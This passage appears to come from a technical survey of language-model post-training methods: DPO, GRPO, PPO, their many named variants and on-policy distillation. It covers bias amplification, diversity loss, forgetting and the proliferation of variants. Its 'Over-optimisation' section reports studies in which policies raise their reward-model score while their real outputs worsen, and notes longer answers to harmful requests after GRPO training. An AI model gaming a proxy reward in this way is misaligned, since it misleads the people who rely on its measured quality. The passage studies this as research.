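$$\pi(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2 + \frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\,\right]$$

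If a randomly chosen person judges each pair, $\gamma$ is the difference between the two shares, here 0.2. If a reward model always scores A above B, $\gamma$ is 1. The table shows the probability of A in each case:

| $\beta$ | DPO or RLHF | GRPO, random person judges | GRPO, reward model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| 0.04 | >99.9% | 91% | 98% |

The last column would be the same for a 51/49 or a 99/1 split, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference in scores. With the same reward model, RLHF's result would depend on the size of the majority. The pressure to stay near the reference model differs between rows, because the rewards have different scales and GRPO uses the swapped KL term. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model under GRPO would always give answer A.

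*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different regulariser, under which the optimal policy matches the preferences implied by the reward model. This suits questions of opinion but not questions with one correct answer, where a policy should not be wrong as often as people are.

### Training on two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested these effects in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often disagreed. They paraphrased half of the questions to make training data, and varied the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, in most cases followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

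The main measure was how often a model's most likely answer matched the first group's, among answers that matched either group. If this figure was 75% after training on a 60% share, the model had amplified the imbalance by 15 points. Averaged over the shares tested, the maximum possible amplification was 25 points. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a preference, then tried to remove it by varying the mixture in the last stage of training.

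| Training | Average amplification (points) | Models that no final mixture made neutral, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.4 | 0 |
| Supervised, DPO | 16.5 | 6 or fewer |
| Supervised, GRPO | 8.9 | 6 or fewer |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 10 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 17 |

The amplification figures depend partly on how amplification is measured. A model that gave the larger group's answer a 60% probability on every question would match a 60/40 dataset exactly, but its most likely answer would always be that group's. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but shrank for every sequence, and it shrank most for supervised fine-tuning. They warn that the ranking of the sequences also depends on the measure.

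GRPO's low amplification is surprising given its objective. For each prompt, the reward function sampled one group's answer in proportion to that group's share and scored all eight responses against it. With no KL penalty, the optimum was always to give the larger group's answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were often too confident for GRPO to reach this optimum, because nearly identical responses produce little or no gradient. This would also explain why the sequence ending in DPO and then GRPO amplified least but was worst at removing an existing preference.

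DPO has difficulty removing preferences because of its loss. When the labels are balanced, the optimum is the reference model. The reference model here was already biased, so the bias remained almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the mixture in the data, whatever the model's starting point, and a share between 40% and 60% was enough to make every model neutral.

On questions the training data did not cover, the models' preferences shifted in the same direction but by less than the data's imbalance. When models reasoned before answering, their preferences were roughly proportional to the mixture.

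### Over-optimisation

A policy can keep improving on the measure used in training while its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by letting one reward model play the part of human judges. Its labels trained a second reward model, which then supplied the policy's rewards. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the first model's score under reinforcement learning followed

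$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula above fitted them well. With weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

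The objective and the model's size both affected the degree of over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately under all three losses. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. This is some evidence that IPO's finite target helps, although GPT-4's judgements were the only measure of quality in the main experiments.

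Under DPO, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were both weak indicators of summary quality. Likelihood displacement was not a clear sign of worse summaries either, since win rates improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely. This is likely because DPO does not control responses outside the dataset.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that training with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, made responses much longer, including answers to harmful requests. The reward is a more likely cause than GRPO itself, because if a reward favours detail in every answer, any effective optimiser will tend to produce it.

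### Diversity

Each objective can narrow the range of a model's responses differently. Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever variety its demonstrations have. DPO with a small $\beta$ exaggerates preferences, as in the 60/40 example. GRPO without a KL penalty has no term that keeps less common correct answers from becoming rarer.

Suppose a policy solves a problem by one correct method 60% of the time, by another 30% of the time, and fails the other 10%. Both methods earn the same reward, so the KL-regularised optimum would keep their ratio at 2 to 1. But the policy gradient reinforces the first method more because the policy samples it more often. If the two methods and the wrong answer each have their own logit, the ratio reaches about 4 to 1 when the error rate has fallen to 1%.

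Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety at each stage of training for Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how different the responses were in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
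|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from reasoning traces that two other models had generated. The Instruct model started from Think's supervised checkpoint and continued on data from more sources, which restored some of the variety. DPO then removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The same sequence of methods therefore had different effects depending on the earlier training data.

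RL-Zero, which skipped the first two stages, kept most of its diversity but was much less accurate. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 57% to 64% of the decline in diversity remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one programming test.

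The difference matters most when a model gets several attempts. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts, the first solves almost every problem and the second still solves half.

On GSM8K, training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The base model was right 56% of the time with one attempt, but with 16 attempts every model found at least one correct answer on 94% to 97% of problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. On the programming test HumanEval, Think beat Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lost with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%). Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook models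 trained on verifiable rewards when both had many attempts.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for supervised fine-tuning and for GRPO without a KL penalty. The GRPO models did better on unrelated benchmarks than supervised models with the same accuracy on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made little difference in most of their comparisons, so the penalty does not explain the advantage.

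Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four methods on the science task. Models trained with GRPO and online rejection sampling, which use the current policy's responses, forgot little. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and a version of SimPO, which use fixed responses, forgot more. GRPO and SimPO both lower the probability of incorrect responses and the other two do not, so the source of the responses mattered more than the negative examples. The comparison covers one task, and SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model trained with DPO would forget.

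The proposed explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. In the example of Australia's capital, keeping only the reference model's correct responses produces a policy that gives plain "Canberra" three times as often as the longer answer. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.92, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use the longer answer would also remove every error, but the divergence would be 2.30.

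Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy gradient converges to the closest such policy. Ordinary gradient steps can drift away from it, as they did in the example with two solution methods. In a small image-classification task, the KL divergence measured on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models it explained 71%, so other causes may also contribute.

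The strongest evidence that the data matter more than the loss comes from experiments that changed only the data. In the image task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that training on correct responses generated once from the starting model was not enough, but regenerating the responses at the start of each pass over the data greatly reduced forgetting.

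How much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning also depends on how well the demonstrations suit it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model. That second Qwen3 model also outscored the models trained by reinforcement learning on a test of graduate-level science. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the forgetting to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks.

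The gap between the methods can also be small. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained on programming averaged 41.8% on other tasks after GRPO and 41.4% after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's successful answers. A model can still lose abilities during on-policy training, as InstructGPT did under PPO.

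## Why have so many named variants appeared, and which have lasted?

By March 2026, Li's codebase for comparing post-training methods held 51 algorithms, including DPO and 19 of its variants. Li dates all 19 to 2024, the year after DPO appeared. *The GRPO Family* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 20 variants of GRPO. The largest batch came from a single automated search in March 2026, which produced and tested 63 GRPO variants (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, 2026). These counts overlap, and researchers have no agreed rule for how big a change must be to count as a new method.

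Few of the variants have spread beyond the teams that named them. Xie and colleagues rated ten GRPO variants by how widely others had tested them. Only DAPO and GSPO got the top rating, reserved for methods that other teams have reproduced or adopted.

### Sixty-three variants from one search

The search system, POISE, keeps an archive of every algorithm it has tried, with the code, training curves, scores and a written diagnosis of each. A round of the search works as follows:

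1. POISE selects three earlier algorithms as parents. It favours high scores and unusual designs, and also estimates which parents are likely to have strong descendants.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives a parent's record, contrasting entries from the archive and ideas from published papers. It proposes several modifications, and a screening step picks one.
3. The system writes the code, checks it against the proposal and repairs faults.
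4. It uses the new algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tests the model on six benchmarks.
5. The language model writes a diagnosis of the result, which joins the archive.

GRPO scored 47.8 on a weighted average of the benchmarks, and the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5. VM-AV-GRPO computes the group's mean and spread only from correctly formatted responses, and gives the others a fixed penalty. Of the 63 variants, 24 scored above GRPO. The median variant scored 47.0 and the worst 14.1.

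The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, had an average score 4.6 points higher than GRPO's, but 3.3 of those points come from a difference of five problems on AIME 2025. VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 of that benchmark's 30 problems and GRPO solved 8, where a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. AIME 2025 makes up 20% of the average.

Xia and colleagues report one score per algorithm, without error bars. If all 63 variants were equally good and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 63 would typically score about 4.7 points above their average. The true variation is unknown, but DPO's scores in Li's study, which used a different test, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. The search also used these same six benchmarks to choose parents, so the winning score is not from held-out data.

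Comparing parents with their descendants also suggests a lot of noise. When Xia and colleagues compared pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs. They see this as a reason to keep weak parents in the search, but the result is close to chance and would also be expected if the differences between parents' scores were mostly luck.

The names of the variants are not a reliable guide to what helped. The biggest jump on the way to the winner came from AV-GRPO, which gained 3.1 points over GRPO and takes its name from "analytic-variance scaling". It divides by the left-hand side of

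$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^2 - \bar r^2} \; = \; \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

and the right-hand side is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. The only new element in the scaling is a minimum value for the divisor. AV-GRPO also had a stricter formatting penalty and a weaker bonus for varied output, so the gain may have come from those, or from chance.

Another variant, BN-GRPO, scales advantages the same way as REINFORCE++ with a group baseline but has a few other changes. BN-GRPO scored 3.6 points below GRPO, although REINFORCE++ with a group baseline had beaten GRPO in its own developers' tests.

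### Cheap to make and cheap to test

DPO and GRPO each consist of a few parts that researchers can change separately. For GRPO, five ways of computing the advantage, three averaging rules, six treatments of the importance ratio and the choice of whether to filter prompts already give 180 combinations.

Some published methods are therefore very similar. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes WAPO, which trains only on responses with above-average rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, its expected update is $(1-p)\nabla_\theta\, p$, so it maximises $p - p^2/2$ and gives hard prompts the most weight. Two earlier methods, RAFT++ and PSR, also learn only from successful responses. RAFT++ averages over each response's tokens and does not subtract the group's mean reward, while PSR has no importance ratio. WAPO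 subtracts the mean, limits the ratio and divides by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does.

Shared software makes such combinations quick to try. In Li's codebase, adding an algorithm requires writing only a new loss function, because all the methods share the code for loading models, handling data and evaluating results. POISE used verl, an open-source training library, in much the same way.

The tests can also take little compute. Li's study of about 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 140,000 GPU-hours, and that for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, at about 7.1 million on newer hardware.

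These figures show that variants are easy to produce, but the claim that this ease caused the proliferation is an inference. POISE comes close to demonstrating it. Once proposing and coding a variant took almost no human effort, one team produced more GRPO variants than Xie and colleagues had catalogued from the whole field.

### Small gains on noisy tests

Small-scale tests also make it easy to find an apparent improvement. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with GRPO and four of its variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, every method scored either 20.0% or 23.3%, which is six or seven problems out of 30. Averaged over five benchmarks, the methods ranged from 42.1% to 45.2%. They list two checkpoints from different points in their method's training, and the second averaged 44.1%, the same as DAPO, so changing the checkpoint made as much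 difference as switching to DAPO. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed order when the test grew to 500.

Untuned baselines add to the problem. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, an essay on the first wave of changes to GRPO, suggests a rule of thumb for reinforcement learning papers. If a method does not beat its baseline by about a factor of two, the gain probably comes mostly from tuning or other confounding factors. This is too strict as a general test, since a method cannot double a baseline accuracy of 60%. But the concern is well founded, because IPO and SimPO have both moved from near the bottom of one comparison to near the top of another after a change of settings.

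Verma calls the published record "the small fraction of runs that worked". If many teams each try several changes and publish the ones that score higher, the literature will fill with small reported improvements even if most of the changes do nothing. The noise is well documented, but nobody has measured how many variants exist because of it.

### Credit and secrecy

A name makes a method easy to cite, which gives researchers a reason to present a small change as a new algorithm. The evidence for this is indirect and doesn't show why people chose the names. PrAg-PO, for example, stands for Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization, but the change is to the prompts. It trains with up to 35 instruction templates, each with a matching formatting reward, and uses a loss that combines GRPO with two of DAPO's changes. Some other names mark an area of application, and Xie and colleagues list separate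 variants for medicine, computer interfaces and images. Interconnects accepts DAPO as a new algorithm by the customs of reinforcement learning, but calls it "pretty much GRPO++".

Commercial secrecy has produced at least one chain of names. In July 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAO, which depends on an extensively pretrained critic. According to *Li²SAO* (2026), that critic is not public, so the paper introduced LiSAO, a version without it. LiSAO learned slowly at first, and the paper named the version that fixes this Li²SAO. All three names appeared within about three months.

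Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete, frontier-scale post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers, and that the open literature has large gaps. A likely inference is that this pushes academic work towards loss functions, which a small team can study on a small model, and away from data and infrastructure.

### The case for the repairs

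Developers created many of the variants to fix failures they met in training. GSPO came from trouble with mixture-of-experts models, and CISPO from a run in which clipping kept the model from learning from words that mark a change of direction in a solution. Most small comparisons don't include these conditions. Li found that no variant of DPO beat the original, but tested them in short runs on a fixed dataset with a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model. The result is therefore not evidence against fixes for unstable routing or for responses from an outdated policy.

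SAO includes a useful fix for asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps updating while long responses are still being generated. Different parts of one response can then come from different versions of the policy, and storing all those versions to compute exact ratios is impractical. Hou and colleagues instead divide each token's current probability by the one the inference engine recorded when it generated the token. If this ratio falls outside a set range, 0.7 to 6 in their mathematics runs, the token contributes nothing to the update. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule ignores the sign of the advantage. It resembles IcePop but needs one fewer set of probabilities.

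They tested this rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which solved competition mathematics problems with the help of Python. Averaged over four benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 67.7% |
| GRPO with the new rule | 79.6% |
| SAO (the new rule and a critic) | 83.6% |

GRPO stayed stable with the rule but collapsed after about 160 steps without it. The score given for the run without the rule is the last valid one before the collapse. A 12-point difference between a stable run and one that collapsed is much easier to believe than a difference of one or two points between stable runs.

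The main argument against treating every repair as essential is that the repairs overlap. Khatri and colleagues found that once a recipe was stable, going back to an older loss lowered its performance ceiling very little. A team therefore needs some remedy for each kind of instability it meets, but seldom needs all the published ones. Interconnects similarly argues that the papers build up understanding over the years, but that most of the changes they propose are likely to help a large run less than well-tuned data.

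Li draws a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their output from real images. GANs also attracted many named variants, but Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that most did not outperform the original under controlled evaluation. Li suggests that this may be a general pattern for families of modified loss functions. The comparison fits DPO's variants better than GRPO's, because most DPO variants aim to get a slightly better model from the same preference pairs, while several GRPO variants determine whether a long training run fails.

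### What a name refers to

Different papers can use the same or nearly the same acronym for different methods. GRPO also names a preference method that protects the worst-served group of annotators, and ODPO can mean offset or online DPO. The earlier R-DPO corrects for length, Li's RDPO is a "robust divergence penalty", and RobustDPO handles noisy data. Li's SGRPO is a form of ordinary GRPO, but the S-GRPO that Xie and colleagues list shortens responses. Descriptions of a single method can differ too. Li calls CISPO a sentence-level method, whereas MiniMax applies the method's cap to each token.

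Different formulas under one name cause more trouble, because they change the baseline that new methods claim to beat:

| Name | Used by | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Lu and colleagues | Averages over all tokens in the group |
| GRPO | Lanchantin and colleagues | No length division and no importance ratio |
| GRPO | Hou and colleagues | Higher upper clipping limit |
| GRPO | YSS and colleagues | Ratios of up to 10, with no working lower limit |
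| DAPO | YSS and colleagues | Ratios from 0.1 to 10, and no division by the standard deviation |

In practice, "GRPO" now usually means the first of these. Lu and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning libraries, including TRL, verl and slime, use token averaging. Someone who runs "GRPO" from such a library is therefore already using one of DAPO's changes, and adding token averaging to this baseline would have no effect.

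YSS and colleagues had a good reason for their unusual settings, since they tuned each baseline to perform well in their experiments. But the tuned methods behave very differently from the published ones. The original DAPO lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.0128 before clipping stops it, while their settings let it rise to 0.1 within the same batch. Their version also drops the division by the standard deviation, a change that Dr. GRPO introduced. Their finding that DAPO collapsed in several runs applies to this modified version.

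Even descriptions of the same paper can differ. Xie and colleagues list Dr. GRPO and GSPO as methods that need a reference model, while Lu and colleagues say that both drop the KL penalty, the only reason GRPO needs a reference model. A method's settings for the advantage, averaging, ratio limits and KL penalty identify it much better than its name does.

### What large models used

Developers of large open models have used far fewer objectives than the number of names suggests, and GRPO was never the only one that worked. DeepSeek-R1, which made GRPO famous in January 2025, came out on the same day as Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Interconnects, Kimi k1.5 used a different policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, had no critic and took its baseline from several responses. Soon afterwards, Open-Reasoner-Zero trained a 32-billion-parameter model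 with PPO after failing to get GRPO to work well. Interconnects concluded that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm" and that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more.

Companies training at scale then modified GRPO to suit their own models. MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO. Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO and credits it with part of the improvement in later Qwen3 models. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, still uses the name. According to the model card for DeepSeek-V4, released more than two years after the DeepSeekMath paper, DeepSeek trained specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO before combining them.

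DPO is still used as a middle stage of training. Ai2 used it in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, between supervised fine-tuning and training on verifiable rewards.

The clearest reversal is the return of PPO's critic, which GRPO had removed. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2, a model of about 750 billion parameters designed for long tasks such as coding and research. According to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the attempts had become so long that the team split them into pieces, which made it hard to compare each attempt with a group average, as GRPO does.

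Hou and colleagues, who developed the SAO method that Z.ai used for this training, give another reason. GRPO cannot train on a group until its slowest response is finished, and by then the policy has changed. SAO generates one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. Without a group to supply the baseline, it needs a critic. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update and keeps the critic's attention layers frozen, because Hou and colleagues traced most of its instability to those layers. When the model uses tools, the advantage calculation skips the text that the tools return, since the policy did not write it.

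When GRPO and SAO used the same rule for dropping tokens, they performed about equally for the first 400 steps, and then SAO did better. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%, a difference of 14 problems. These experiments used the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so they do not show how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2.

*Li²SAO* reports more mixed results. Without the pretrained critic, the method did worse than GRPO on reasoning problems with a single answer but better on tasks with many steps. To fix this, the method started with GRPO's group averages and switched to the critic once the critic had learned enough. Wei and colleagues report that generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on their terminal tasks, not counting tools and test environments. As tasks get longer, developers gain more from a method that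 needs fewer attempts.

| Model | Year | Reported objective |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | CISPO, with parts of DAPO |
| Later Qwen3 models | 2025 | GSPO |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | PPO with a critic (SAO) for long tasks |

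### Parts that outlived their names

Several parts of the named variants have become common settings. Libraries now usually use DAPO's token average, and DAPO's higher upper clipping limit is part of what Hou and colleagues call standard GRPO. Lu and colleagues describe removing the KL penalty as common practice. SAO adjusts $\lambda$ to response length using a rule from VAPO, although VAPO collapsed in the SAO experiments.

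The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) shows how a large project picks from the variants. The team trained most of its specialist models for single-turn tasks with a token-level GRPO objective based on DAPO. Before training, it filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, instead of using DAPO's dynamic sampling. It kept a small KL penalty only where a model needed to stay close to its starting point. It also froze the routers that choose experts, which removes one of the problems that led to GSPO and leaves the loss unchanged.

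The principle behind dynamic sampling has lasted better than the procedure, since developers still remove uninformative prompts but differ on when to do it. Corrections for the training–inference mismatch are at an earlier stage, and new names for them are still appearing. Lambert cites StableReinforce, in the training service Tinker, as an example of industry adopting score centering. In his lecture, he describes frontier reinforcement learning as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, with the learning signal coming mainly from the data.

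### Several teachers, one student

In 2026, several developers added on-policy distillation, a training stage whose objective is neither DPO nor GRPO. They train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and then use distillation to combine the specialists into one model. Lambert traces the recipe to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. He lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models among those that use it.

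The final model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt acts as the teacher and computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training then reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the student's own responses. A simple way to do this is to give each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

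where $\pi_E$ is the teacher, and to use it in an ordinary policy gradient. The software treats $A_t$ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Unlike GRPO, which gives a whole response one advantage, this method scores every token separately. Because the responses come from the current policy, the student gets correction on the mistakes it actually makes.

The estimate is noisy, however, because it looks at only one of the possible next tokens. Suppose there are three:

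| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.39 |

The KL divergence is 0.58, the negative of the average advantage under the student's probabilities. But a single sample gives an advantage of −1.61, +0.22 or +1.39, and the student samples the third token, which it most underrates, only 10% of the time. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this variance often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position, which requires the teacher's probability for every token, not only the sampled one.

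Developers also differ in how much of the final training comes from teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. Xiaomi could combine the teachers' token-level signal with advantages from ordinary rewards when training MiMo-V2-Flash, so the student could also learn from whether its answers were correct. Six of Motif 3's seven teachers were trained with GRPO, and the seventh, for software engineering, was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

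Distillation has therefore moved the older objectives to an earlier stage, where they are still used to train the teachers. Each teacher can also have a different objective, such as GRPO for one specialist and supervised fine-tuning for another, because distillation uses only the teachers' probabilities.

Named variants of distillation are already appearing. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites SCOPE, which changes the weighting, and a generalised version meant to make the student outperform its teacher. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) adds a signal from the teachers' internal representations. Its experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student for 62 updates, on fewer than 8,000 responses.
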